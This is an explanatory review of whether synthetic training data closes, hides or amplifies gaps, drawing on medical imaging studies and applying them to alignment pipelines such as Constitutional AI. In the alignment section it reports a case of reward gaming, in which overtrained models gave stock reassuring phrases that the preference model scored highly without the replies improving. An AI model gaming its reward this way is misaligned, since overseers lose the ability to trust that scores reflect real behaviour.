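# Synthetic training data and its gaps: evidence from medical imaging applied to AI alignment

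## How generated data can close, hide or amplify a gap

Synthetic data is training or test data produced by a model rather than collected from the world. Developers use it when real examples are scarce, expensive or private. Medical researchers generate X-rays and skin photographs to enlarge small datasets. AI companies generate conversations, and judgments of those conversations, to teach language models how to behave. The model that produces the data is called the generator, and it is often not the model that learns from the data.

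Developers usually generate data because the real data has a gap, such as too few patients or too few requests of a certain kind. The generated data may close the gap, hide it by raising test scores while leaving it unchanged, or widen it. Medical imaging is a good field for finding out which has happened, because researchers can test a finished model at another hospital and count its mistakes on real patients. Such a clear test is rarely possible in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

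### Two hospitals

Suppose Hospital A trains a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, and Hospital B wants to use it. The source distribution is the population and conditions the training data came from, which here means Hospital A's patients, scanners and working habits. The target distribution is the population and conditions in which the model will work, which here means Hospital B's. External validity is how far a result found at A holds at B. A blind spot is a kind of case that the model gets wrong because A's data lacks or misrepresents it. For example, the review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a fracture classifier that learned from younger patients. Its specificity, the share of people without a fracture whom it correctly cleared, dropped sharply on an older group.

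Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran the two-hospital test in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They scored models by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One model trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center scored 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network.

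Much of that 0.931 came from differences between the hospitals rather than signs of pneumonia in the lungs. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH's, so a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital reached 0.861. A network could also identify the hospital from the image alone, with more than 99.9% accuracy for both. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the pooled model scored only 0.805 at one and 0.733 at the other.

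Zech and colleagues then deliberately produced the problem. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and changed only how the cases were divided between the two. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 inside those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the inside score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. A developer who saw only the inside scores would have picked the second model, which was probably the worse one. This is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the error ranges around its two scores overlap.

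Drops of this kind are common. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that X-ray models lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested a model from Duke University that classifies the edges of breast masses. It scored 0.95 at Duke, 0.63 on patients from Emory University and 0.70 on images from the vendor iCAD. Scores for predicting malignancy fell less, by an average of 0.12 across the models they tried, with overlapping error ranges. According to *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, only 6% to 13% of papers on AI in medical imaging include a test on outside data, and in one review of studies that did, performance fell in 81%.

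### Where generated data gets its information

Can a generator repair this? Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, wrote down what a repair has to achieve. The developer starts with base data from the source distribution and trains a model on it; call that model $\theta_{base}$. The developer then picks an augmentation source, which is whatever the generator draws on: the base data itself, another institution's records, expert knowledge, or a model that has already learned from a large outside collection. The generator produces synthetic examples, and training on the base data and the synthetic examples together gives a second model, $\theta_{aug}$. Write $Q$ for the target distribution and $L_Q$ for a model's average error there. The augmentation has worked if

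$$L_Q(\theta_{aug}) < L_Q(\theta_{base}).$$

How realistic the generated images look does not appear in this condition, and neither does the score at Hospital A.

Kulynych and colleagues divide augmentation by where the generator's information comes from. In bootstrapped augmentation, the generator has learned only from the base data, while in external augmentation it also draws on other sources. They expect little from bootstrapping, because a generator trained only on Hospital A's images can recombine what those images contain but has no information about patients whom Hospital A never sees. If the base data differs systematically from the target, the synthetic data inherits the difference and may exaggerate it. The remaining benefit of bootstrapping is regularisation, since extra, slightly varied examples can keep a model from fitting the accidents of a small sample.

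Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, measured how much synthetic images improve classifiers under easy conditions, with new test images from the same distribution as the training images. They trained four kinds of generator and four kinds of classifier from scratch on six image collections, two of them medical, and added up to eight synthetic images for every real one. Accuracy rose in some combinations and fell in others. On blood cells, two of the generators helped almost everywhere. On skin images, with 72 real examples of the rarest class, the same two generators mostly lowered the accuracy of three of the four classifiers. Ordinary augmentation, which flips, crops and distorts real images, reached most of the largest gains at the same number of training steps.

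Kua and Song derive an upper limit on how far a classifier's error can exceed the lowest error its design allows. Let $\alpha$ be the number of synthetic images per real image, $n$ the number of real images, and $d$ the total variation distance between real and generated images, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. One term in the limit is proportional to $\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}d$ and reflects the harm from training on images that are slightly wrong. Another is proportional to $1/\sqrt{(1+\alpha)n}$ and shrinks as the training set grows. Adding eight synthetic images per real one cuts the second term to a third of its original size but raises $\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}d$ from zero to $1.78d$. The generated images therefore have to be very close to the real ones to lower the limit overall, and when $n$ is already large they can lower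 it only slightly. The limit is loose, and Kua and Song use it to explain the direction of their results, not the size.

Bootstrapping can still narrow the gap when a model does badly on a group that is rare in the training data but described well enough by it. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, show that training puts the boundary between "sick" and "healthy" where it suits most of the cases, which can leave some of a small group's sick patients on the healthy side, however large the whole sample is. Adding synthetic cases from the group moves the boundary back. They show that with a perfect generator and unlimited data, this is the same as counting the group's real cases more heavily, so the improvement comes from information that was already in the data but that training had underused. In their simulations, synthetic cases generally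 did better than reweighting, but results became unstable once the group had shrunk to a few dozen examples.

*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) shows the same dependence on real data. The researchers added the same 40,000 demographically balanced synthetic slices to real training sets of different sizes. With all 58,499 real slices, the worst-served subgroup's Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.17 to 0.33. This was a real gain, though the score was still poor. Adding the synthetic slices made results worse when the training set had only 500 real ones.

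If the base data lacks a group altogether, information about that group has to come from outside. Kulynych and colleagues give two examples where this happened. In a Google image study, the generator had also learned from unlabelled images of the deployment setting. In the other example, developers of text-to-image generators had a second model rewrite short, vague web captions in detail, and the generators then followed instructions better. The second model supplied new information because it had itself learned from carefully chosen, detailed descriptions. Kua and Song point out that, for large pretrained generators, real images retrieved from the generator's own training collection match or beat its generated images on natural-image benchmarks. On this evidence, the benefit comes from the outside information, and a generator is one way to supply it. The information also has to concern the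 target, so a generator trained on other populations does little for Hospital B.

### Checking the result

Finding out whether error on the target fell requires testing the model on labelled cases from Hospital B. Testing on held-back patients from Hospital A measures error at Hospital A, and when the two hospitals differ systematically, the result does not show how well the model works at B. Kulynych and colleagues describe a circular problem. Developers generate data because they lack data from the target, and for the same reason they often cannot check whether the generated data helped. But testing takes less data than training. A few hundred target cases are too few for training, which might need thousands, but may be enough for a test. A developer with no target cases cannot tell whether the generated data made the model better or worse there.

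In an invented example, a group of patients makes up 0.5% of cases at the source and 20% at the target. The model errs on 5% of other patients and 30% of the group. Total error is therefore 5.1% at the source (0.995 × 5% + 0.005 × 30%) and 10% at the target (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%). The developer then adds synthetic data, and error on other patients falls to 4%. The table gives three possible outcomes for the group.

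| | Error, everyone else | Error, the group | Total at source | Total at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before synthetic data | 5% | 30% | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| After: group's error halves | 4% | 15% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| After: group's error unchanged | 4% | 30% | 4.1% | 9.2% |
| After: group's error rises | 4% | 36% | 4.2% | 10.4% |

Synthetic data closes a gap when the error on blind-spot cases falls, as in the second row. It hides a gap when the reported score improves but that error does not fall. It amplifies a gap when that error rises. It can hide and amplify a gap at the same time, as in the last row, where the source score improves from 5.1% to 4.2% while the target score gets worse.

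These outcomes are nearly impossible to tell apart in the source column, where they differ by a tenth of a percentage point. A test on 10,000 source patients has a standard error of about 0.2 points and would include only about 50 patients from the group. The majority also dominates total error in Ma and colleagues' theory, so they compare accuracy on a balanced population instead.

Total error at the target is a better measure, but it can also mislead. In the third row it drops from 10% to 9.2%, which any developer would report as a success, even though the group's error hasn't changed. Hundreds of test cases may also be too few. A random sample of 300 target patients includes about 60 from the group, and the standard error of the total is about 1.7 points, far too large to detect a rise in total error from 10% to 10.4%. If the developer instead tests 300 patients from the group, the standard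 error on the group's 30% error is about 2.6 points, and a rise to 36% starts to be detectable, especially if both models read the same X-rays. But a developer would have to suspect this group already to run that test, and a blind spot may well be one that nobody has thought to list.

### How developers generate alignment data

A language model begins as a program for continuing text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) explains how developers turn the model into an assistant. They first fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, better set of texts in which answers follow questions. Writing such answers by hand is slow, so they also let the model write several answers to each question and keep the best. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and developers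 can use enough of these choices to train a preference model, which scores answers by itself. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant produces answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

People originally made these picks. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, replaced part of this human work by training an assistant to be harmless without any human labels on harm. They guided the training with a constitution, a written description of how a developer wants its model to behave. Their constitution was a short list of principles, 16 for each of the method's two stages, which they say they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way.

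The first stage works by critique and revision. Bai and colleagues gave an assistant trained only to be helpful a prompt meant to draw out bad behaviour, such as a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant recommended an app. They then told the same model to point out what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that this was an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. When they told it to rewrite the answer, the new version advised against breaking into the wifi. They repeated the critique and revision four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. Then they fine-tuned a fresh model on the prompts and revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. By their own account, the critiques were often inaccurate, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm.

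In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another model received the conversation, both answers and one principle, and had to choose between the answers. The probabilities it gave the two answers became the label, so a narrow preference counted for less than a clear one. Using a model's judgments of which answer is better in place of human judgments is called AI feedback. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 of these comparisons on harmlessness and added 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. They trained a preference model on both sets, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

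Crowdworkers who talked with the resulting models judged them less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. Part of this difference may come from a change in instructions. The workers who labelled the older data often rewarded evasive replies, while those in the new test were told to prefer answers that engage and explain. In one small case, the preference model's scores also rose without the replies improving. After too much training, the models answered most hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which the preference model evidently scored well.

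*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a general move since then from human to AI judges. It treats alignment data as the output of a pipeline in which a model proposes answers, a judge rates them, and the ratings become a training signal. Training in such a pipeline uses only answers that a model produced. If no prompt or answer involves a kind of behaviour, no judge can rate that behaviour.

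### Deployment as the second hospital

In alignment, Hospital A corresponds to the prompts and answers in the training pipeline. Bai and colleagues used 42,496 prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke the model and 140,335 that a model wrote after seeing examples. The generator corresponds to the model that writes the revised answers, or the judge that labels them. Hospital B corresponds to deployment, where users make requests that the crowdworkers never tried. A blind spot is a kind of harm that the prompts don't cover or that the judge consistently misjudges.

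Constitutional AI does not fit cleanly into either bootstrapping or external augmentation. The assistant criticises and rewrites its own output, which Bai and colleagues call bootstrapping, but the constitution comes from outside, and the models also use what they learned from their original training text. It is harder to say how much of this outside information bears on the blind spots. Bai and colleagues note that the principles contain few bits of information. A principle of choosing the less harmful answer relies on the model to recognise harm. If the model fails to recognise some kind of harm, the critique will miss it, the revision will keep it, and the comparison will not penalise it. Generating more data in the same way would repeat the omission.

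The 2022 check was also closer to testing at Hospital A than at Hospital B. Real people did the judging, which is an important strength, but they held conversations that Bai and colleagues describe as "similar in distribution to" the training conversations, though distinct from them. This is like testing on new patients from the same hospital. Bai and colleagues warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release models that people have not thoroughly tested and observed.

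Results are also harder to check in alignment than they usually are in medical imaging. Moffett and colleagues could compare their model's predictions with biopsies, but in a conversation a person or an AI has to judge whether the answer was acceptable. Human labels on a small sample can help to correct an AI judge's labels. But if the same kind of model writes the training data and grades the test, the data and the grading may both miss the same cases, and the score won't reflect the gap.

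Anyone who uses generated data, at a hospital or at an AI company, therefore needs to know what outside information came with it and what real data from the target was used to check the result.

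## Google's generated tissue, X-ray and skin images

The strongest evidence that generated images can help at a new hospital comes from Google. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on lymph-node tissue, chest X-rays and skin photographs, then tested them on images of real patients from places that had supplied no labelled training images. Adding generated images to the training data raised scores at the new places in all three experiments. The 2023 preprint, which has the same title, has longer appendices, and one of its headline numbers is hard to reconcile with the published version.

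### How the method works

The generator is a diffusion model. To train one, developers add random noise to real images until nothing recognisable is left, and train a network to remove the noise a little at a time. To make a new image, they start from pure noise and have the network remove it in the same way. Ktena and colleagues also gave the network a description of each training image, such as the diagnosis and sometimes the hospital or the patient's sex, so that they could later request, for instance, an image of a melanoma on a man. Where an image had no diagnosis, they filled that part of the description with zeros, so the generator could also learn from images that no expert had labelled, which ordinary classifier training can't use.

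Google generated the tissue images directly at 96 by 96 pixels. The X-rays and skin photographs needed more detail, so one diffusion model produced them at 64 by 64 pixels and another enlarged them to 224 or 256 pixels a side.

Next comes the choice of what to generate. The general recipe keeps each disease as common as it is in the real data but draws evenly across groups, so that a source with ten times as many women as men yields a synthetic set with equal numbers of each. The last step is to train a classifier on a mixture. If $\lambda$ is the share of real images in the mixture, training looks for the classifier $\theta$ that minimises

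$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\ell(\theta)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}[\ell(\theta)],$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer on one image and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images. Ktena and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and kept the one that scored best on validation data. They ran every setup from five random starting points. In the X-ray and skin experiments they also gave all classifiers the same number of training steps, so longer training can't explain the gains there.

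The three experiments applied this recipe differently, and the differences matter for working out where the gains came from.

| | Tissue | Chest X-rays | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description used by the generator | Diagnosis and hospital | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and a demographic attribute |
| Extra unlabelled images | 1.8 million, all from source hospitals | None | From the source and both targets |
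| Generated share of the training mix | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Published relative gain at the target | 48.5% (accuracy) | 5.2% (AUROC) | 63.5% (sensitivity to high-risk conditions) |

### Tissue from an unseen hospital

The tissue images are small patches cut from lymph-node slides in CAMELYON17, a public collection from five hospitals. The classifier decides whether a patch contains breast cancer that has spread. Hospitals stain their slides differently, so the colours vary, but the share of cancerous patches is about the same at each hospital. Ktena and colleagues consider this the simplest of their settings.

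The collection holds 455,954 labelled patches, including the test data. The training set was 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and the final test set was 85,054 patches from a fourth. Patches from a fifth hospital were used in choosing between models. The generator also learned from 1.8 million unlabelled patches from the three training hospitals.

In the preprint, the best model beat a baseline without augmentation by 7.7 percentage points at the test hospital. The published article gives a relative improvement of 48.5%. These cannot both be gains in accuracy over the same baseline. If 7.7 points were a 48.5% improvement, the baseline would have scored about 16%, but guessing scores 50% when half the patches contain tumour. The figures would agree if 48.5% were a reduction in the error rate, from about 16% to about 8%, but the published article lists it under accuracy.

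A more useful comparison is with a classifier trained on real patches whose colours had been randomly altered, a simple way to address differences in staining. The gain over that classifier was only 3.2%. The best model used both methods, since Ktena and colleagues also altered the colours of the generated patches.

Generated patches helped more when labels were scarce. Ktena and colleagues cut the labelled patches from two of the three training hospitals to 1,000 and then to 100, and the synthetic data narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served training hospitals. The article reports a narrowing of 20 percentage points in its text but 30 in its summary table. With one to ten labelled patches, the method performed as well as the baseline did with 1,000, at least on new patches from the training hospitals.

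They illustrate how this can happen with an artificial example in which each class is a cluster of points. A model fitted to 10,000 unlabelled points finds the clusters, a few labelled points identify each cluster's class, and the model can then generate any number of labelled points. In the tissue experiment, the 1.8 million unlabelled patches had the same role as the 10,000 points, and the baseline classifiers had no access to them. Some of the gain may therefore come from the unlabelled patches, and another method of learning from them might have done as well. But none of those patches came from the test hospital.

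### X-rays without target images

For the X-ray experiment, Ktena and colleagues trained both the generator and the classifier on 201,055 images from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. They tested the classifier on 17,723 images from ChestX-ray14, the NIH's collection, and used no NIH images to train either model. They trained the classifier to detect five conditions: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema), and consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces.

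Average AUROC on the NIH images rose by 5.2%, and the gap in AUROC between men and women shrank by 44.6%. Both figures are relative, so a gain of 5.2% would take a score of 0.75 to about 0.79. The published article also gives the reduction in the gap as 0.031, which implies that it fell from about 0.07 to about 0.04. Since the average rose while the gap shrank, AUROC almost certainly improved for the sex with the lower score, so the generated data seems to have partly closed the gap.

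That result is more surprising than its size suggests, because *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that removing demographic shortcuts from medical classifiers made them fairer at the source but not in new places. In the Google experiment, the gap shrank at the new place even though nobody had tried to balance the sexes. Ktena and colleagues described each image to the generator by diagnosis alone and reused the real images' labels when generating. (Researchers at Stanford later built RoentGen-v2, a generator for demographically balanced chest X-rays.) The gap between racial groups also shrank by 31.7% on CheXpert, but it couldn't be measured on the NIH collection, which has no race labels. Even on CheXpert the figure is uncertain, because it compares the best- and worst-served of 15 recorded categories, and the smallest had 30 people in the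 test set.

The gains were also uneven across diseases. AUROC for cardiomegaly rose by 21.1%, while atelectasis barely improved on the NIH images. If the cardiomegaly figure is also a relative gain on the NIH images, and the five conditions had similar starting scores, cardiomegaly would account for about four-fifths of the average improvement and the other four conditions would have gained only about 1% on average.

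Ktena and colleagues trained the final X-ray classifier only on generated images, because that mixture gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. But they warn that their results don't mean generated data can replace real data. They recommend generated data only as a complement to further data collection, with testing on real patients, ideally from outside the source of the training data.

### Skin photographs with target images

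The labelled skin photographs came from 16,530 remote consultations in Hawaii and California and covered 27 conditions. The two outside test sets were 6,639 images from Australia, mostly of serious conditions, and 3,900 from Colombia, with a mix of conditions much closer to the American one. Only the American images had labels during training, but the generator also learned from unlabelled Australian and Colombian images.

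To see what happens when a group is rare, Ktena and colleagues cut the number of images of men in the training set to 1,157, 115 or 19, while keeping 8,972 of women. Their main measure was high-risk sensitivity, the share of three kinds of skin cancer that the classifier recognised. The headline result comes from the version with 115 images of men rather than the one with 19. Generated images raised sensitivity over the baseline by 27.3% at the source and by 63.5% in Australia, where slightly more than half the patients were men. The gap between the sexes in Australia became 7.5 times smaller. Given the published reduction of 0.044, this implies a fall from about 5 percentage points to less than 1.

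The 63.5% gain is also relative, so its effect on patients depends on the starting sensitivity. It would raise a sensitivity of 20% to 33%, or one of 50% to 82%. The preprint counts hives as a fourth high-risk condition and the published article does not, yet the gains are identical in both.

The rise in sensitivity probably doesn't come only from the classifier predicting cancer more often, because accuracy over all conditions held steady or improved on every test set. Ktena and colleagues also counted the patients with high-risk conditions whom the models from all five training runs misclassified, which is close to a direct count of errors in the blind spot. There were fewer such patients with generated images than with standard augmentation, including among Australian men. The gains were smaller in Colombia, and when the training set included 1,157 men, the generated images slightly lowered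 performance at the source.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. According to an appendix to the preprint, Ktena and colleagues discarded generated images of the four most common conditions because the benefits were concentrated in the rarer ones. This tilted training towards rare diseases, and the two most common conditions in the Australian set are skin cancers that were rare in the source data. One baseline repeated images from the rarer sex and another used a loss function designed for imbalanced data, but none simply repeated images of the rarer diseases. Ma and colleagues' result on reweighting is a reason to want that comparison. Ktena and colleagues also chose the filter partly because of its results on outside test data, so those data were not a fully independent test of the final gains.

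### What dermatologists made of the images

Three dermatologists each rated 488 generated skin images, covering four common and four high-risk conditions. On average they judged 50% good enough to diagnose, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points between raters. Their first diagnosis matched the requested condition 56% of the time, and one of their top three matched 67.7% of the time. On real images of the same eight conditions, a larger group of dermatologists scored 54% and 67.1%.

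Ktena and colleagues take this as evidence that the generated images, when diagnosable, represent their conditions about as well as real ones. The comparison is not exact, because answers were checked against the requested condition for generated images and against the combined opinion of the other dermatologists for real ones. The real images were also ones on which most raters had agreed. There is no matching figure for how many real images were good enough to diagnose, although some real photographs also show the wrong body part or a poor view.

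The classifier improved even though half of a sample of these images was no use to a dermatologist, so poor-quality images can evidently still be useful for training. Realistic images can also fail to be useful for training, and Ktena and colleagues warn that they may make non-experts overconfident in a system.

### Why the X-ray scores rose

Kulynych and colleagues attribute the success of these experiments to two outside sources of information, the unlabelled target images and the broad knowledge in pretrained models. This fits the skin experiment well, since the generator, unlike the baseline classifiers, had learned from Australian photographs. Ktena and colleagues always trained the skin generator on unlabelled images from all three places, so it is unknown how much the Australian photographs contributed.

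The explanation does not fit the X-rays, because neither model had any NIH images. Pretraining doesn't account for the difference either. Ktena and colleagues list pretraining only for the classifiers, and the baseline was pretrained on the same large Google collection of general images, called JFT. The generator did learn from some CheXpert images that the classifier could not use because their labels were marked uncertain, but those images came from the source data. The tissue experiment is a second, weaker counterexample, since it used no images from the test hospital and still gained 3.2% over altered colours.

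Kulynych and colleagues conclude that synthetic data "cannot improve generalization to a target distribution" unless its source adds information about that target. The X-ray result suggests this is too strong, but the gains are compatible with their more cautious claim that bootstrapping can still help through regularisation.

A classifier can improve without new information because source data often supports several rules that work equally well at the source. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models, for example, could rely on the lungs or on signs of which hospital took the X-ray. Any change in training that makes a classifier rely more on the lungs will lower its error elsewhere, even if the developer knows nothing about the new hospital. Ktena and colleagues describe diffusion models as a form of regularisation. But a generator won't necessarily weaken the rule that fails at the target.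 It might reproduce that rule, and a good result on the NIH's images doesn't exclude that possibility for a third hospital.

Ktena and colleagues suggest several explanations for the generated images' effect, including that they are more typical examples of each disease than the real images. Experts had confidently labelled only five of the more than 15,000 real skin images as melanoma, whereas the generator could produce any number of clear examples. The dermatologists' ratings give this explanation some support, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody compared a classifier trained on typical generated images with one trained on untypical ones.

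A more specific possible explanation for the X-ray gains is that generated images loosen the links between diseases that tend to occur together, but the evidence doesn't fit it well. In CheXpert, about half of the patients with atelectasis, consolidation or oedema also have a pleural effusion. The overlap is much lower for most pairs of conditions in the NIH collection, so a classifier that treated an effusion as a sign of atelectasis would do worse there. But Ktena and colleagues generated their X-rays from the real images' labels, which kept the same combinations of diseases. Atelectasis also overlaps heavily with effusion, so its detection should have improved more than most, but it hardly improved.

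Ktena and colleagues also examined the classifier's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image just before it outputs a diagnosis. If these features are similar for images from two places, the classifier may be unaffected by differences between the places that are unrelated to disease. The researchers measured the similarity with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of features that is zero when their distributions match. Training with generated images made this distance 18.6% smaller, on average, than standard augmentation did.

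However, RandAugment, which applies random combinations of simple image changes, brought the features closer still. The distance between the source training images and the outside images was 0.78 with standard augmentation, 0.63 with generated images and 0.47 with RandAugment. But RandAugment did not improve high-risk sensitivity in Australia. Ktena and colleagues suggest that it removes differences between places but leaves the classifier relying on misleading correlations. If they are right, closer features alone don't predict better results elsewhere.

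They also found that in classifiers trained with generated images, 5.4% fewer principal components (the main directions along which features vary) were needed to account for 90% of the variation. They took this as a sign that the classifier had dropped information specific to one place. RandAugment also reduced the number, so this measure has the same weakness.

These feature measurements all come from the skin experiment, in which the generator had learned from target images, so they can't explain the X-ray improvement, which happened without target images. Another possible explanation, which Ktena and colleagues did not test, is the way they made the X-rays. Generating an image at 64 by 64 pixels and then enlarging it may lose fine detail that identifies a scanner or hospital but keep the outline of the heart, which would fit the large gain for cardiomegaly. Researchers could check this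 by shrinking real CheXpert images to 64 pixels, enlarging them with the same kind of model and training a classifier on the results. Both X-ray collections are public, but Google DeepMind's *augmentations_medical_images*, the code released with the article, includes trained models only for the tissue experiment, so they would have to train the enlarging model again.

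## Stanford's demographically balanced chest X-rays

RoentGen-v2, a generator from Stanford University, makes chest X-rays of patients of a requested age, sex and race. Curtis Langlotz, one of its developers, says in a Stanford Medicine (2025) feature that such images could reduce bias by adding training data for groups that have too little. Ktena and colleagues had tested generated X-rays at one outside institution. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, tested RoentGen-v2's images at four and compared several ways of combining them with real ones. The images usually improved results at the outside institutions, and much depended on whether the classifier was trained on them before the real images or on both together.

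### From one hospital's reports to 565,154 images

The real images come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Moroianu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, a general text-to-image model, on about 68,000 of these X-rays. They paired each X-ray with a line of text containing the patient's age, race and sex and the radiologist's summary of the findings.

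They then turned each summary into eight requests for fictional patients, a man and a woman from each of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White), with ages within five years of the original patient's. For example, a report of a collapsed lung in a White man of 60 would also lead to a request for a collapsed lung in a Black woman of about 60. Each disease stayed as common as it was in the real data.

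Three existing classifiers estimated the sex, race and age of the patient in each generated image. The researchers kept an image if the sex and race matched the request and the age was within seven years. Otherwise they generated a new image, up to three times, before dropping the request. They started with 623,712 requests and ended with 565,154 images. (Eight versions of the 66,760 reports in the training set would make only 534,080 requests, and the article doesn't explain the difference.) The final set has about 156,000 images each for White, Black and Hispanic patients but 97,903 for Asian patients, so it is not quite balanced by race.

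### Mixing against pretraining

Moroianu and colleagues trained classifiers in four ways and tested them on about 137,000 real X-rays from five institutions. They trained one classifier on only the real Boston images, one on only the generated images, and one on a mix of both. They pretrained the fourth on the generated images and then fine-tuned it on the real ones. The table gives the average AUROC over eight labels.

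| Test collection | Real only | Generated only | Mixed | Pretrained on generated, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, Boston (source) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert, Stanford | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH, Maryland | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest, Spain | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr, Vietnam | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing real and generated images left the source score unchanged but raised the scores on CheXpert, NIH and PadChest by 0.030 to 0.035. Training on generated images alone lowered the source score but still raised the other three. Testing only on source data can therefore miss a benefit as well as a gap. A developer who tested only in Boston would have seen no reason to use the generated images, even though they improved the scores elsewhere.

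Mixing had no effect on the VinDr score, but pretraining raised AUROC on VinDr and every other collection, by 0.045 on average. The 6.5% increase that Moroianu and colleagues report is relative, and their abstract calls the measure accuracy, although it is AUROC. The VinDr score was still weak after pretraining, at 0.683.

The gains from mixing levelled off at about 300,000 generated images, or between four and five times the number of real ones. One would expect this plateau, because once the generator has been trained, further images come from the same model and add no data from new patients.

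The pretrained classifier also needed fewer real images. It matched a classifier trained on all 66,760 after fine-tuning on fewer than 10,000. But the generator had already learned from 68,000 real images and their reports, so the method saves real data only for someone who can obtain the generator or its images but not the original records.

Moroianu and colleagues did not isolate why pretraining works better than mixing. Real images made up only about a tenth of the mixed training set, whereas the pretraining recipe used them last. The pretrained classifier also started from scratch, while the others started with weights learned from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The error ranges come from resampling the test patients, so they don't show how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs.

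An earlier experiment suggests one reason the order could matter. Khosravi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetically enhanced*, trained a diffusion model on 72,053 CheXpert X-rays and varied its guidance, a setting that makes the requested features more pronounced. They trained classifiers on the generated images and tested them on real ones. Classifiers trained on images made without extra guidance scored 0.797, close to the 0.805 of those trained on real images. The score fell to 0.741 with guidance of 4 and to 0.698 with guidance of 7.5.

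The Stanford team generated its images with a guidance setting of 4. The two programs may not use the same scale, but diseases in the RoentGen-v2 images are probably somewhat too obvious. Fine-tuning on real images could correct for this more than mixing in a small share of them would. The difference in guidance would also help explain why Khosravi and colleagues, who used no extra guidance, found that mixing did improve the source score, from 0.782 to 0.804. This explanation is a guess, since Moroianu and colleagues report results for only one guidance setting.

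### Fairness between groups

Moroianu and colleagues divided the patients by sex and age and by sex and race. VinDr had too few patient records for this, and only MIMIC and CheXpert recorded race. Pretraining raised AUROC for every sex-and-age group in the other four collections and for 15 of the 16 sex-and-race groups. The score for the remaining group, Asian women in MIMIC, did not change significantly. These group results are better evidence than a rise in the overall score.

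The gaps between groups changed less consistently. The AUROC gap between the best- and worst-served sex-and-race groups stayed at 0.149 on MIMIC and fell from 0.051 to 0.038 on CheXpert, with overlapping error ranges. The gap between sex-and-age groups narrowed on MIMIC, CheXpert and NIH, but grew from 0.295 to 0.315 on PadChest, even though every group there improved.

They also measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with an abnormality whom the classifier labels "no finding". Pretraining narrowed the difference between groups in every comparison, by 19.3% on average. On MIMIC, for example, the difference between sex-and-race groups fell from 26 to 21 percentage points. But the classifiers trained only on generated images had the smallest differences between sex-and-age groups, so the recipe with the best AUROC was not the fairest by this measure. The article doesn't report the underlying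 rates, so a difference could have shrunk because the best-served group got worse. The largest differences, both between sex-and-age groups, were still 52 points on MIMIC and 49 on PadChest.

It is unclear whether balancing the patients caused any of this. Testing that would have required an equally large generated set with Boston's original mix of patients, which the researchers didn't make. In Ktena and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the gap between men and women shrank without balancing.

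### What the generator and the filters already knew

RoentGen-v2 counts as external augmentation because Stable Diffusion had already learned from general images and captions. It is unknown how much of that knowledge concerns chest X-rays in Spain or Vietnam. Rewriting the requests added no new observations, only the assumption that a finding in one patient's report looks much the same in a patient of another sex or race. In real data, a disease may be more common in one group, so a classifier can use signs of the group to predict the disease. Pairing every report with all eight kinds of patient removes that link from the requests, but not necessarily from the images.

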